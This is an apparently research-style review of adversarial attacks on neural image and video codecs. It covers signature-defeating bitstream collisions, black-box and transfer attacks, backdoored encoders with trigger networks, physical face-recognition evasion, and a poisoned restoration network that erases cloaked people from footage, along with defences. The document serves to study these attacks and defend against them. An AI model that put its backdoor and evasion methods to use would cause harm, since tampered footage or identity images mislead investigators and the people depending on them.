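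An attacker who knows about the defence could try to get round it, for example by calculating gradients on the full-precision network and then correcting the result on the defended one. Madden and colleagues report no such attempt, but experiments on classifiers give some reason to think it could work. *David and Goliath* (2024) found that low precision makes gradients more likely to become useless to an attacker even when the network is not truly robust. For two of its attacks, pictures prepared on a full-precision network fooled the 8-bit version more often than pictures prepared on the 8-bit version itself. The 0% result therefore shows that the defence stops the published attack, but gives little evidence about whether it would stop an attack adapted to it.

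It is also unclear how much the defence reduces compression efficiency, because its reported results cover only attack success. In video codecs, the loss depends heavily on numerical precision. *Streamable Neural Video Compression* cites a penalty of up to 80% in compression efficiency from using 8-bit integers in one design, but reports virtually no loss when most of another codec runs in 16-bit floating point.

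### One signature, two possible originals

Suppose a camera photographs an empty loading bay and compresses the picture to a file, F. It calculates a hash of F with SHA-256, a standard function that reduces any file to 256 bits, and signs the hash with a secret key. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If the signature is valid when someone checks it later, F has not changed since the camera signed it, and decoding F shows the empty bay.

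Somebody then produces an uncompressed picture of the same bay with a van in it and claims it is the original. An investigator compresses it with the camera's codec, gets exactly F, and finds that the hash and signature match. The hash function has worked properly, because it received the same file both times, but the signature cannot show which of the two pictures the camera compressed. The investigator can expose this forgery by decoding F, which still shows an empty bay. The noise in the supposed original is another warning sign.

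The reverse case is worse. Suppose an attacker can insert a doctored picture between the sensor and the encoder. The doctored picture shows the van but compresses to F, so the signed file decodes to an empty bay. Decoding F doesn't help, because the decoded picture is the false one. The signature still proves that the file is unaltered, but not that the decoded picture resembles what entered the encoder. The attacker doesn't need an exact collision, since any attack that makes the decoder show an empty bay would work.

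Some identity documents could use a similar process. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* describes compressing a face to at most 1,024 bytes, signing it together with other data and printing the result as a barcode. An inspector later scans the barcode and compares the decoded face with the person present. If applicants could submit their own digital photographs, a doctored one might look like the applicant to a clerk but decode to an accomplice's face. The paper tests JPEG AI and other neural codecs for this purpose, but its adversarial tests do not cover collisions.

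Signing a hash of the uncompressed pixels would distinguish the two pictures of the loading bay, but checking it would require keeping the uncompressed picture. Recompressing a supposed original and comparing the files is an unreliable check even without tampering. *Streamable Neural Video Compression* tested one video codec on 12 graphics processors from four generations. At full precision, the same video produced a file with a different SHA-256 hash on each generation. Two valid JPEG AI encoders can also produce different files from the same photograph.

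## What must an attacker know and control?

Nearly all published attacks on neural codecs assume the attacker has the codec's weights and can change the digital picture before compression. Attackers who can only submit pictures and look at the results have achieved very little. Someone who can replace the encoder can do much more, as Yu and colleagues showed in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger*.

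### From the sensor to the courtroom

In the loading-bay example, the camera's sensor records light, a processor turns the readings into a picture, and the encoder compresses it into a file. A recorder stores the file and an investigator copies it. A decoder on another computer then rebuilds the picture, and somebody views it, runs recognition software on it or prints it for the court. A person could interfere at any of these points.

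| Point of interference | Access needed | Published codec experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Picture before encoding | Ability to change pixels, and usually the encoder's weights | Nearly all, including those of Chen and Ma, Liu and colleagues and Kalmykov and colleagues |
| Encoder | Ability to replace its weights | Yu and colleagues |
| Stored file | Ability to overwrite the file | None known |
| Decoder | Control of the viewing computer | None known |
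| Decoded picture | Ability to edit or swap an image file | Needs no attack on the codec |

Changing a picture before encoding is easiest when the attacker supplies the picture, for example by uploading a photograph to a website that recompresses it. A camera usually contains both the sensor and the encoder, so the attacker would have to compromise the camera's software or be limited to changing the scene.

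An attacker who can overwrite the stored file can decode it, edit the picture and compress it again with any compatible encoder, without searching for a perturbation. A tampered decoder could show a false picture from a genuine file, but only on the computer that runs it, so opening the file on another computer would expose the fraud.

### Why not simply edit the picture?

An attacker can edit a decoded picture with an ordinary image editor and no knowledge of the codec, and the result can look much better than the damaged pictures that whole-photograph attacks produce. The main reason to alter the picture before compression instead is that the attacker then never has to edit the file. If the camera signs each file, a later edit breaks the signature, but a change made before encoding leaves it valid.

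However, an attacker who fully controls the encoder's input could get the same signature with a plain forgery. To hide a van, they could feed the encoder an edited picture of an empty bay, without needing a picture that shows the van but decodes to an empty bay.

An adversarial image is worth the trouble only if somebody checks or keeps the picture before compression. Otherwise, the attacker could more easily submit the false picture directly. A clerk might approve an uploaded portrait, or a guard might watch the uncompressed live feed while the recorder stores the compressed version. The harmless-looking input passes the check, and the false picture appears later. The doctored kitten picture in Kos and colleagues' scenario works the same way, because the sender sees nothing wrong with it.

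A saboteur, by contrast, may want the compression itself to fail. Liu and colleagues' attack makes the stored files larger, which an attacker could not do by editing decoded pictures.

### Ways to get hold of a codec

The weights of JPEG AI and many research codecs are public, so an attacker can download them, though people may call this "reverse-engineering." The attack studies mostly used such published models.

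If a manufacturer keeps its weights private, an attacker could try to extract them from a device. A camera that compresses pictures without contacting a server must store the encoder's weights, although the manufacturer can encrypt them or lock the chip. No published codec attack appears to have started with extracted weights, so it is unclear how hard extraction would be.

An attacker could also send many pictures through the codec, collect the files or reconstructions, and train a substitute network to imitate the codec. They could then use the substitute for a transfer attack. This requires no access to the inside of the device, but the attacker must be able to submit pictures and see the output.

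### Does a public standard give the attacker everything?

Chen and Ma consider white-box access realistic because a standard codec has to be public, and Wu and colleagues justify their white-box tests the same way.

The argument is strong for the decoder but weaker for the encoder, which the JPEG AI standard does not specify. An attack has to work through the encoder, and the latent attack by Kos and colleagues doesn't use the decoder. A manufacturer that kept its encoder private would therefore withhold the network an attacker needs most.

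A private encoder might still resemble the public one, because it has to produce latents that the standard decoder can turn into good pictures. The two should roughly agree on ordinary photographs, but they could differ a lot on adversarial images. Making a new encoder for an existing decoder seems fairly easy. Yu and colleagues retrained only the encoder, using 100,000 public photographs, and the codec still worked normally on clean pictures. Nobody appears to have tested whether a perturbation made with the public JPEG AI encoder works on a manufacturer's own version. Many manufacturers may use the public encoder, in which case Chen and Ma's argument holds.

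Differences between devices are probably a smaller obstacle. Chips can round numbers differently, which can change a few latent values. One changed value would prevent an exact bitstream collision, but it would hardly affect an attack that only has to ruin the picture.

### When the quality setting is unknown

An attacker may know the codec but not the quality setting, since many systems adjust it to the available storage or bandwidth. To test how much this matters, Wu and colleagues first built a separate adversarial image for each of six quality settings. They then built single images meant to work at all six, giving more weight during the search to the settings where the attack was doing least damage.

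The table shows the average results for attacks on picture quality, file size and mixtures of the two. Squared error is on the 0-to-255 pixel scale.

| Codec | Rise in squared error: setting known / unknown | Extra bits per pixel: setting known / unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ballé2016 | 2,158 / 119 | 0.30 / 0.21 |
| Ballé2018 | 522 / 79 | 1.66 / 0.47 |
| Minnen2018 | 649 / 72 | 8.52 / 1.16 |
| Cheng2020 with attention | 434 / 96 | 1.53 / 0.50 |
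| Song2021 | 1,796 / 194 | 1.84 / 0.72 |
| HiFi-VRIC | 311 / 137 | 7.64 / 5.25 |
| STF | 180 / 76 | 12.50 / 1.43 |
| LIC-TCM | 1,427 / 140 | 3.94 / 0.46 |

When the attacker didn't know the setting, the added squared error fell by a factor of 2 to 18. Files also grew less, but HiFi-VRIC's still gained more than 5 bits per pixel. HiFi-VRIC and Song2021 use one set of weights for all settings, whereas the other codecs have a separate model for each. Sharing weights may make it easier to find one picture that works at every setting, especially in attacks on file size. JPEG AI has four adjustable models, so the difficulty of finding such a picture may be in between.

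JPEG AI's encoder can also choose the setting itself. According to *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, it can compress a picture repeatedly, first finding a model that comes close to the desired file size and then adjusting the parameters. An attacker with the same encoder and size target could run this search too. However, perturbations tend to enlarge files, which could push the encoder to a coarser setting than the attacker planned for. The attacker would have to check the final picture and perhaps start again.

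### Reusing a perturbation

A perturbation made for one photograph can damage others. Chen and Ma added a perturbation computed for one Kodak photograph, unchanged, to the rest of the set. PSNR dropped by amounts similar to the drop for the first photograph. They call these tests preliminary, but conclude that a universal perturbation is possible.

This matters most for live video. Kalmykov and colleagues' attack needs 20 minutes for one photograph, and in that time a camera running at ten frames a second records 12,000 frames. An attacker with a reusable pattern would not have to search again for every frame. But the test covered only attacks that ruin the picture. To turn one number plate into another, the pattern would have to fit the plate's position, size and lighting.

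Perturbations carry over less well to other codecs. Chen and Ma tested transfer between four designs, and between models of one design trained for different quality settings, and describe it as relatively small. They attribute this mainly to their method, which they had not designed for transfer, so one designed for transfer might do more damage.

Bychkov and colleagues are more positive about transfer between quality settings. They found that perturbations often worked on other versions of the same codec, particularly the diffusion codec CDC, and that those made for low bitrates remained effective at higher ones. They also found some transfer between different designs, and cite JPEG AI as an example of transfer from a less stable codec to a more stable one. The studies' conclusions may differ because they used different codecs and objectives. Madden and colleagues' bitstream collisions also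 transferred only between closely related codecs.

An attacker who knows which codec a camera uses, but not its exact setting, has a reasonable chance of ruining a picture, at least with some codecs. The chance is much lower if they also have to guess the codec.

### Attacks without the weights

Liu and colleagues tested a substitute for the target codec in their attacks on file size. Their DCT-Net imitates JPEG. Its layers for the DCT and for division by the quantization table are fixed, so only the small network that estimates file size needs training. They made a version for each of five JPEG quality levels, ran their white-box attack on all five, and then gave the resulting pictures to the neural codecs. This takes less work than copying the target, because training DCT-Net doesn't require the target's outputs.

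The table shows how many times larger the files became. The black-box figures are for the best of the five substitutes, so an attacker would need to know which one to use or be able to compare the resulting file sizes.

| Codec | Lowest quality: white-box / black-box | Highest quality tested: white-box / black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Factorised, no hyperprior | 1.62 / 1.16 | 2.54 / 1.55 |
| Ballé2018 | 4.48 / 1.32 | 6.56 / 1.90 |
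| Minnen2018 | 56.33 / 1.38 | 17.07 / 1.95 |
| Cheng2020 without attention | 5.98 / 1.41 | 19.83 / 1.81 |
| Cheng2020 with attention | 2.83 / 1.42 | 8.62 / 1.80 |

The black-box attack increased file size by a factor of at most 1.95, compared with 56 for the white-box attack. These maxima come from different quality settings. On the model where the white-box attack reached 56, the black-box attack reached only 1.38.

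File sizes also grew fairly evenly across the codecs under black-box attack, while growth under white-box attack varied enormously. The perturbations borrowed from the substitute probably add detail that is hard for any of these codecs to compress, but don't exploit the particular weakness that makes Minnen2018's files grow so much. Random noise of the same strength had little effect, so the substitute gave the attacker some advantage. Liu and colleagues expect that a neural codec would make a better substitute than DCT-Net, but the best ones take weeks to train.

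Attacks on the reconstruction have been even less successful without the weights. Bychkov and colleagues adapted two well-known methods from research on classifiers. NES estimates the gradient by trying many small random changes, while Square Attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. Both did negligible damage, even though each could submit 10,000 pictures to the codec per photograph.

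The 1,179,648 pixel values in a Kodak photograph help to explain this. If an attacker used all 10,000 attempts to measure the slope in different random directions, the typical cosine similarity between the estimated and the true gradient would be about

√(10,000 / 1,179,648) ≈ 0.09

The estimated gradient would be almost unrelated to the true one, which an attacker with the weights can compute exactly at every step. Searching a smaller set of patterns, such as coarse waves, could improve the estimate, but only if that set contains the directions that the codec magnifies.

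Nobody appears to have published an effective query-based attack on reconstruction by late 2026. Bychkov and colleagues call the problem open, and Kalmykov and colleagues leave black-box versions of their attack to future work. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding*, a survey from October 2026, says that perturbations made on a substitute model may transfer to unknown codecs, but the two papers it cites for this, from 2016 and 2017, are general studies of transfer that predate most of these codecs.

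Recognition software is much easier to attack in this way. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* uses "no-box" for attackers who have neither the model nor a chance to query it. It describes an earlier attack that used a small substitute model, trained on ten face pictures, to cut the accuracy of a commercial celebrity-recognition service from 100% to about 15%. That result is weak evidence about codecs, because an attack on a recogniser only has to change its answer, while an attack on a codec has to change the decoded picture.

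### Backdoored encoders

Developers who download a trained codec from an untrusted source could unknowingly install a backdoored encoder, which misbehaves only when a picture contains a hidden pattern called the trigger.

The survey attributes backdoors to triggers hidden in the training data, but Yu and colleagues changed the encoder's weights directly. They argue that poisoning the data would be a poor way to attack a codec. An attacker can mislabel a classifier's training pictures, but a codec learns to reproduce its input, so there is no separate label to falsify.

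In one backdoor attack, the attacker starts with a trained codec but has no access to its original training pictures. The attacker retrains the encoder on public photographs and leaves the decoder and the probability model unchanged. At the same time, the attacker trains a second network to produce the trigger. This network splits the picture into patches, applies the DCT, adds a pattern to selected frequencies and converts the result back to pixels. The attacker trains both networks so that the codec compresses clean pictures normally but misbehaves in the chosen way on pictures with the trigger.

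The trigger's mean squared error is at most 0.000025, which corresponds to 46 dB or a typical change of 1.3 brightness steps. This limit is a quarter of the squared error in Chen and Ma's usual attack. Once trained, the trigger network can process a new picture without a long search.

In one test, Yu and colleagues put four triggers into a single Cheng2020 encoder. On clean Kodak photographs, the backdoored codec scored 30.85 dB at 0.260 bits per pixel, compared with 31.08 dB at 0.275 for the original, so an ordinary quality test would probably not reveal the backdoor. The triggers had these effects:

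- **File size:** the average rose to 9.05 bits per pixel, about 35 times the normal size, while the picture quality stayed normal. A Kodak photograph would go from about 13 to 445 kilobytes.
- **Picture quality:** PSNR fell to 5.02 dB, a typical error of 143 brightness steps, at a normal file size.
- **Cars:** scene-labelling software labelled 78.2% of the targeted car pixels as road.
- **Vegetation:** the software labelled 95.3% of the targeted vegetation pixels as buildings.

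The attacks on scene-labelling software need not visibly damage the picture. In a separate test of the car trigger at six quality settings, the attack succeeded between 58% and 82% of the time. The decoded pictures with and without the trigger differed by a mean squared error of about 0.00007, or 41 dB. Yu and colleagues trained the attack against one labelling network and tested it on another, so the attacker did not need to know exactly which network would analyse the pictures.

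The trigger that hides a person's identity is presented as a way to protect privacy. Face-recognition accuracy was above 90% on decoded pictures without the trigger. With it, accuracy fell to 3% at the lowest quality setting but only to 56% at the highest.

To get these results, the attacker has to get the altered encoder into the victim's system and later add the trigger to every picture they want to affect. Somebody with that much control could program the encoder to replace pictures outright, but a backdoor has the advantage that the encoder behaves normally when tested with clean pictures. *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression* extends the method with triggers designed to survive processing before the picture reaches the encoder.

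JPEG AI could also be vulnerable to this kind of attack. A backdoored encoder could write files that follow the standard, and every genuine decoder would show the same wrong picture. But Yu and colleagues tested only Ballé2018 and Cheng2020.

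## Why do these attacks not carry over easily to a real face in front of a camera?

Nearly all the attacks described so far set pixel values directly, just before the encoder runs. A person walking past a surveillance camera can't do that. They can choose their make-up, clothes and accessories, and perhaps the lighting, but the camera turns all of this into pixels in ways they can't control or see.

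Attacking a codec is also harder than fooling face-recognition software, because the attacker has to put a wrong face in the decoded picture rather than just make the software give a wrong answer. Nobody appears to have published a physical attack that does this.

### From skin to pixels

*Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) explains why digital attacks usually fail in the physical world. Printing loses fine detail, light changes unpredictably, people bend and move, and several cameras may film the same person from different angles. These conditions quickly weaken patterns that are too faint to see. *VIPA* (2026), which attacks image classifiers with projected light, also notes that real cameras easily erase subtle perturbations.

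Some of the steps between a face and the encoder cancel a perturbation by averaging its light and dark parts, some move it to the wrong pixels, and some only add an unrelated disturbance.

| Step | What happens to a pattern designed pixel by pixel | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Paint or print | The finest detail disappears, and some colours are unobtainable | Cancels part of it |
| Lighting | The pattern gets stronger or weaker along with the face, and shadows appear | Rescales it and adds to it |
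| Pose and distance | The pattern shifts, tilts and changes size on the pixel grid | Misaligns it |
| Lens and motion blur | Neighbouring points mix | Cancels fine detail |
| Sensor noise | Every pixel gets a random error | Adds to it |
| Colour interpolation | The camera estimates missing colours from neighbouring pixels | Cancels fine colour detail and adds false colours |
| Camera processing | Software removes noise, sharpens edges and adjusts contrast | Can cancel, strengthen or add to it |
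| Resizing | Shrinking the picture averages pixels | Cancels fine detail |
| Successive frames | Every step happens again with a new pose and new noise | Misaligns it afresh |

Blur is easy to quantify. Suppose that a pattern consists of light and dark stripes that repeat every *P* pixels, and that the lens spreads each point into a bell-shaped spot of width σ. The fraction of the stripes' contrast that remains is

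exp(−2π²σ² / *P*²)

When σ is one pixel, stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep 93% of their contrast, while those repeating every 4 pixels keep 29% and those repeating every 2 pixels keep less than 1%.

Colour interpolation further limits what the attacker can control. Most colour sensors measure only red, green or blue at each pixel, and the camera calculates the other two values. A sensor with 768 by 512 pixels measures 393,216 values, but the finished picture has 1,179,648. A digital attacker can set all of these values independently, while a person in front of the lens can influence only the third that the sensor measures.

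Sensor noise is a smaller obstacle to an attack than the software that removes it, which may remove the perturbation as well. Like the random noise in Chen and Ma's tests, sensor noise rarely points in a direction that the codec magnifies, so it rarely cancels a perturbation that does.

The camera's processing doesn't always help the defender. Phan, Mannan and Heide showed in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) that this processing can destroy adversarial patterns but can also introduce or amplify them. They designed attacks on an image classifier that worked through one camera's optics and processing but not through another's. In physical tests with automotive cameras, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded. An attacker who knows the camera model can therefore account for its processing when searching for an adversarial pattern, though the attack then depends more on that model.

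### Two and a half brightness steps

At 40 dB, Chen and Ma's usual perturbation changes a typical pixel by only about 2.5 brightness steps out of 255. A slight change in the light on a real face can easily change pixels by more than that. An attacker would struggle to keep such a faint pattern in exactly the right place.

If a face 15 centimetres wide covers 60 by 60 pixels in a surveillance picture, each pixel covers 2.5 millimetres of skin. Turning the head by one degree moves the middle of the face by about 1.4 millimetres, or more than half a pixel. Stripes that alternate from one pixel to the next almost vanish after a shift of half a pixel, because each pixel then receives half a light stripe and half a dark one. After a shift of a whole pixel, light and dark swap places, and the perturbation pushes the codec in the opposite direction.

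The attacker also has far fewer pixels to change. The face covers 3,600 pixels, which hold 10,800 colour values. That is less than 1% of the number in a Kodak photograph, all of which a digital attacker can control. Digital attackers can also use the area around their target, as Chen and Ma did with number plates, but a person on a pavement can't change the background.

Suppose the codec has to turn this face into another that differs from it by 25 brightness steps at a typical pixel. That difference is ten times the perturbation, so the codec would have to multiply the squared error by 100. This factor is near the top of the range that Chen and Ma measured, and their attacks could aim for any kind of damage rather than a particular face. If the perturbation repeats every 4 pixels and blur removes 71% of its contrast, the required factor rises to about 1,200.

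If a person painted a much stronger pattern on their face, the picture would show the paint even before compression, and a codec that worked well would reproduce it.

Digital attackers also get feedback from the codec. Liang and colleagues used its output to correct every pixel at each of up to 40,000 steps. A person being filmed normally doesn't see the decoded picture and can't correct their make-up between frames. They could rehearse with the same model of camera, but a ten-second walk at 25 frames a second produces 250 different pictures, and the attack would have to work in enough of them to fool whoever watches the recording.

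### Averaging over viewing conditions

Attackers who want a pattern to survive filming usually design it for many views at once. Researchers call this expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the pattern *p* that minimises

average over *t* of *L*(*t*(*p*))

Here *t* is a random combination of brightness, angle, size and blur, and *L* measures how far the result is from the attacker's goal. At each step, the software applies the pattern under a new set of simulated conditions and adjusts it to work better on average. Nguyen and colleagues describe a common addition, a penalty on patterns that would be hard to print or don't look smooth.

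When the search averages over head positions, fine stripes that help the attack in one position hurt it when the head has moved by a pixel. The two effects cancel, so the search discards the stripes. The patterns that remain are usually coarse, strong and easy to see.

Printed patterns can fool recognition software, though often much less well than digital ones. *Across Viewpoints and Time* (2026) describes printed patterns designed to confuse software that interprets video. When filmed, they fooled one model in 32.1% of attempts when it had to predict an action and 28.2% when it had to recognise one. These rates were 3.5 and 5.1 percentage points higher than with ordinary averaging. Changes in brightness, random noise and JPEG compression made little difference to the attack, but stronger blur weakened it, which fits the distinction between steps that only add to a pattern and steps that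 cancel it.

Faint signals can also survive a camera if enough of the system is built to preserve them. *StegaStamp* (2019) describes a way to hide 100 bits in a photograph and read them back after someone prints the picture and photographs the print. The method trains two networks together, one to hide the message and one to find it. An attacker gets no such help from an ordinary codec, which nobody trained to respond to a hidden pattern.

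Averaging is also harder to apply to a codec than to a classifier. A classifier can give the same wrong label for every view, but to turn one filmed person into another, a single pattern would have to produce a decoded face that changes with every movement of the head. There appears to be no published attempt at this on a codec.

### Fooling face recognition

News reports about "invisible" people usually describe attacks on recognition software. For example, South China Morning Post's *How Chinese students came up with an ‘invisibility cloak’* describes InvisDefense, a patterned coat meant to stop software from recognising the wearer as human. The camera still records the wearer, and anyone watching the footage can see them.

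Face-recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and measures how similar that list is to the lists for known people. If the similarity passes a threshold, the software reports a match. With a threshold of 0.30, a drop in similarity from 0.32 to 0.28 turns a match into a non-match, even if the face still looks like the same person to a human. An attacker may only want to avoid a match (dodging), or may want the software to report a particular other person (impersonation).

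For *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) ran one of the larger physical tests of dodging. They painted patterns on 20 people's faces and took 1,120 photographs in five poses and at two distances, including some without paint for comparison. The table gives the average accuracy of ten recognition models.

| Face paint | Average recognition accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.5% |
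| Random pattern | 94.9% |
| Best striped pattern restricted to chosen colours | 82.8% |
| Best pattern overall | 80.2% |

In simulations, the best pattern cut average accuracy to 26.2%. On real faces, five of the ten models still scored above 90% against it, while the two weakest fell to 49% and 55%. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of paint and cameras, because the simulation used a different collection of photographs. The photographs of real painted faces were sharp and evenly lit, which made recognition easy. Several participants could not unlock their phones while wearing the paint, perhaps because phones require a closer match. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that the paint might also work better in searches of very large databases.

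Impersonation usually requires more preparation. An, Yao and colleagues point out in *ImU* that nobody can map each pixel of a digital design to an exact spot on a face, and that cameras usually miss sharp changes of colour. They therefore searched for natural-looking make-up changes that worked across several poses. In one example, a cosmetology student applied the make-up, and the software identified every photograph of the attacker as the chosen target. It identified none as the target when the attacker wore printed glasses from an older method. The older method's physical tests had used models that could recognise at most 143 people, while the software in this example could recognise more than 2,600.

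Attacks that use light can avoid some of the problems with paint. In *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) fitted glasses with an infrared laser that shines into the camera. They report success rates of around 80% within about eight seconds. But the wearer has to stand 20 to 60 centimetres from the camera and keep the laser pointed at it. For the best impersonation results, the attacker also needs to know the recognition model and the face database to choose a suitable target in advance. The attack is meant for unattended automatic gates, and it can leave a bright spot and rings in the picture.

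Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier sticker attack that succeeded 10% of the time when the stickers covered 0.5% of the pixels and 90% of the time when they covered 2.5%. Physical attacks often become more reliable as they become more conspicuous.

Other attacks use projectors or target the earlier step of finding a face. Earlier projector attacks on image classifiers worked only against a single classifier and from a fixed camera position. *VIPA* describes the first projector attack designed to overcome both limits. *Got My “Invisibility” Patch* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes physical patches for evading face detectors whose inner workings the attacker doesn't know.

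All of these attacks target the output of face recognition software. A false match could still lead an investigator to the wrong person, but the picture would show the person who was there, perhaps with strange glasses or stripes on their cheeks. The success rates of attacks on face recognition are therefore very weak evidence about whether somebody could make a codec show a different face.

### A flickering light bulb

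The closest published experiment is an attack on neural video compression, mainly on a codec called DVC. *NetFlick* (Chang, Sheybani and colleagues, 2023) used a smart light bulb that an attacker might install in the same room as a camera. The bulb changes colour slightly from frame to frame in a pattern designed to disrupt compression. To work on live video, the pattern repeats every ten frames and is designed to be effective whatever the camera is filming.

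A flickering light avoids many of the problems of using paint. In one model of this attack, the flicker adds the same colour shift to every pixel, so each frame needs only three numbers, for red, green and blue. Blur can't remove a uniform tint, and head movements don't misalign it.

In digital tests, Chang and colleagues let the flicker change each pixel by up to 20% of the brightness range, or 51 levels. PSNR fell by up to 25.8 dB, and files grew by a factor of up to 2.23. Random flicker under the same limit lowered PSNR by 10.5 dB and increased file size by a factor of 1.6 on average. With the real bulb, PSNR fell by up to 6.5 dB and files grew by a factor of up to 1.6.

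The drop in PSNR may exaggerate the damage done by the codec. The attack measures distortion by comparing each decoded frame with the scene as it looked without the flicker, so the light itself counts as distortion. A uniform change of 0.2 gives a PSNR of

−20 · log₁₀(0.2) ≈ 14 dB

even if the codec reproduces the altered frame perfectly. If the clean video had scored 38 dB, PSNR would fall by 24 dB without any mistake by the codec. If Chang and colleagues scored the test with the real bulb in the same way, the light could also explain much of the 6.5 dB.

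The growth in file size is better evidence of a practical problem, but it may not be specific to neural codecs. Video codecs save space by predicting each frame from earlier ones, and flicker makes those predictions worse, so a conventional codec would probably produce larger files too. Chang and colleagues report no comparison with one, so their results don't show how much of the growth comes from the neural networks.

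The bulb might therefore waste storage or bandwidth, but it can't produce a chosen false picture, because three numbers per frame are enough to tint a room but not to describe a face. In digital tests, Chang and colleagues made video-classification software report actions of their choice with success rates above 90%, but this again changed the software's answer rather than what the video showed.

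No published experiment appears to have used paint, print or light to make a neural codec show a different person, number plate or object. This is only weak evidence that such an attack is impossible, because few researchers study attacks on codecs, most of them start from image files, and hardly any surveillance cameras use neural codecs yet. Some researchers may also have tried and not published their failures. Blur, misalignment and unpredictable processing during capture are better reasons to doubt that such an attack would work.

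*End-to-End Learned Image Coding* suggests that the digital experiments are also useful as stress tests that reveal where a codec's networks are unstable, which can matter even without an attacker. Small faces can change at low bitrates without any perturbation. Someone who wanted to avoid identification might therefore gain more by standing far from the camera than by painting a pattern on their face, though they couldn't choose how the codec would change their features.

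### People who vanished from the footage

The best counterexample is an attack in *Neural Invisibility Cloak* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) that made people disappear from real camera footage. It worked because the attackers had corrupted the camera's own network for removing flaws, such as noise or the effects of rain, from a picture before compression. Manufacturers increasingly use such networks in surveillance cameras.

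The attack assumes a dishonest supplier who trains the network but can't change its design or the software that runs it. The supplier trains the network to remove a cloak with a repeated pattern. When a person wears the cloak, the network fills the area with invented background, but otherwise it works almost normally. Across eight versions of the network, the average PSNR on ordinary tasks was 28.2 dB, compared with 28.8 dB for clean versions, so the attack might go unnoticed in a routine quality check.

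The researchers filmed a person walking in the cloak and tested the network on 960 frames from two clips. They had not used these backgrounds or these images of the cloak in training. A standard object detector found the person in 95% of the unprocessed frames. It found the person in none of the frames processed by the two networks trained with the full method.

People did only slightly better than the detector. Zhu and colleagues asked 89 volunteers to pick out the pictures that contained a person. The volunteers spotted the cloaked person in 91.5% of the unaltered pictures but in only 26.8% of the altered ones. When the researchers told them that someone was hidden in each picture, more than 80% said finding the person took at least some effort.

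The capture process gives little protection here because the attack uses a large, conspicuous cloak rather than a faint pattern. The training pictures show the cloak from different angles and distances, with folds that change as the wearer moves. As in *StegaStamp*, a network has been trained to respond to the signal. The pattern also repeats, so the network can recognise the cloak from any large enough part of it.

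A smaller trigger worked less reliably. In another version of the attack, a coloured patch made the network remove a stop sign. Zhu and colleagues printed signs and patches on paper and made 20 attempts for each position of the patch. The sign disappeared completely in 17 attempts with the patch at its centre, in 14 with the patch in a corner and in 9 with the patch just outside it.

Even with the cloak, the network left traces of a leg when only part of it was visible, failed to remove some areas where the inside of the cloak showed, and could leave the person's shadow or reflection behind. The main test used only two clips, and the paper reports results on recorded frames but no test inside a working surveillance camera.

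The network also can't recover what was behind the person, so any detail it fills in there is a guess, even if a viewer finds it plausible. In the test on real footage, the filled-in area had a PSNR of about 17.7 dB against the true background, which means a typical error of 33 brightness steps.

An attacker might not need full control of the training. Zhu and colleagues also tried contaminating a small part of the training data. The more advanced version of this method removed people much more convincingly with 5% or 10% of the data contaminated than with 1% or 2%.

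In this attack, the false picture exists before compression starts. Even a perfect codec would store it faithfully, and a signature added to the compressed file would be valid. The attack is therefore not evidence that a clean neural codec can remove a person from a picture.

It does make a similar attack on a codec more plausible. A codec's networks also take in a picture and produce a picture, and the backdoored encoders described earlier already respond to digital triggers. Nobody appears to have trained a codec to respond to a cloak, but an attacker who controlled the training could probably use much the same method.

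## Can attacks be prevented or detected?

Published defences reduce the damage from attacks on neural codecs, but none removes the weakness. Developers can retrain the codec on attacked pictures, alter each picture before compression, or make the encoder correct its own errors. Some defences look much weaker once the attacker knows about them. Attacks also leave traces that could reveal them, but nobody appears to have measured how often ordinary pictures would cause false alarms.

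### Retraining on attacked pictures

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked inputs so that it learns to handle them. Chen and Ma start with a finished codec and repeat four steps 1,000 times:

1. Pick eight random patches of 256 by 256 pixels from a training collection.
2. Add random noise to them, then run 300 steps of the attack against the codec's current weights.
3. Compress and decode the attacked patches, and calculate the usual loss from rate and distortion.
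4. Adjust the encoder and decoder to lower that loss.

Step 3 compares each reconstruction with the attacked patch, not the clean one, so the codec learns to reproduce the perturbation at its original strength instead of magnifying it. Preparing each batch took about 22 seconds on one graphics card, or roughly six hours over the whole run. A codec with six quality levels needs six runs.

How much retraining worsens the compression of clean pictures depends on the strength of the training perturbations. With a mean squared error of 0.0001, the same strength as in the attack tests, the retrained codec compressed clean pictures about as well as before. With ten times that error, it became more robust but compressed clean pictures much worse, especially at high bitrates. The stronger perturbations are visible noise, and a codec that has to reproduce noise probably has less capacity left for ordinary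 detail.

*End-to-End Learned Image Coding* measures how much two kinds of defensive training raise the bitrate of a small modern codec called TinyLIC. The first trains the codec to reconstruct an attacked picture so that it resembles the clean original. On four photo collections, this added about 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points to the bitrate needed for the same PSNR. The second trains the codec to make the reconstruction of an attacked picture resemble that of a picture with added noise, and it added only 0.1 to 0.3 points. The increase was much larger for a version of TinyLIC trained to produce realistic detail, which needed 10 to 12 points more for the same perceptual score on one of the collections.

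Developers can also use adversarial training against attacks on file size. *Attack and Defense Analysis of Learned Image Compression* (2024) proposes it after demonstrating attacks on both PSNR and bitrate. A simpler probability model with fewer links between latent values may also help, but it usually compresses less well.

### Flipping and rotating the picture

A perturbation that ruins a picture may do much less harm when the picture is flipped or rotated. Chen and Ma's second defence, the geometric self-ensemble, makes eight versions of the input by flipping and rotating it. The encoder compresses and decodes all eight, reverses the flips and rotations, and keeps the version closest to the input. It also stores its choice in three bits so that the decoder can restore the picture's original orientation.

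This doesn't make clean pictures worse, but encoding takes about eight times as much work and also requires running the decoder eight times. The viewer's computer still runs the decoder only once.

The table shows the PSNR drop under attack, averaged over six quality levels and over codec versions trained for squared error and for MS-SSIM. The retrained codecs in the table are the ones trained with the weaker perturbations.

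| Codec | No defence | Retrained | Ensemble | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballé2016 | 17.29 dB | 11.54 dB | 12.73 dB | 8.98 dB |
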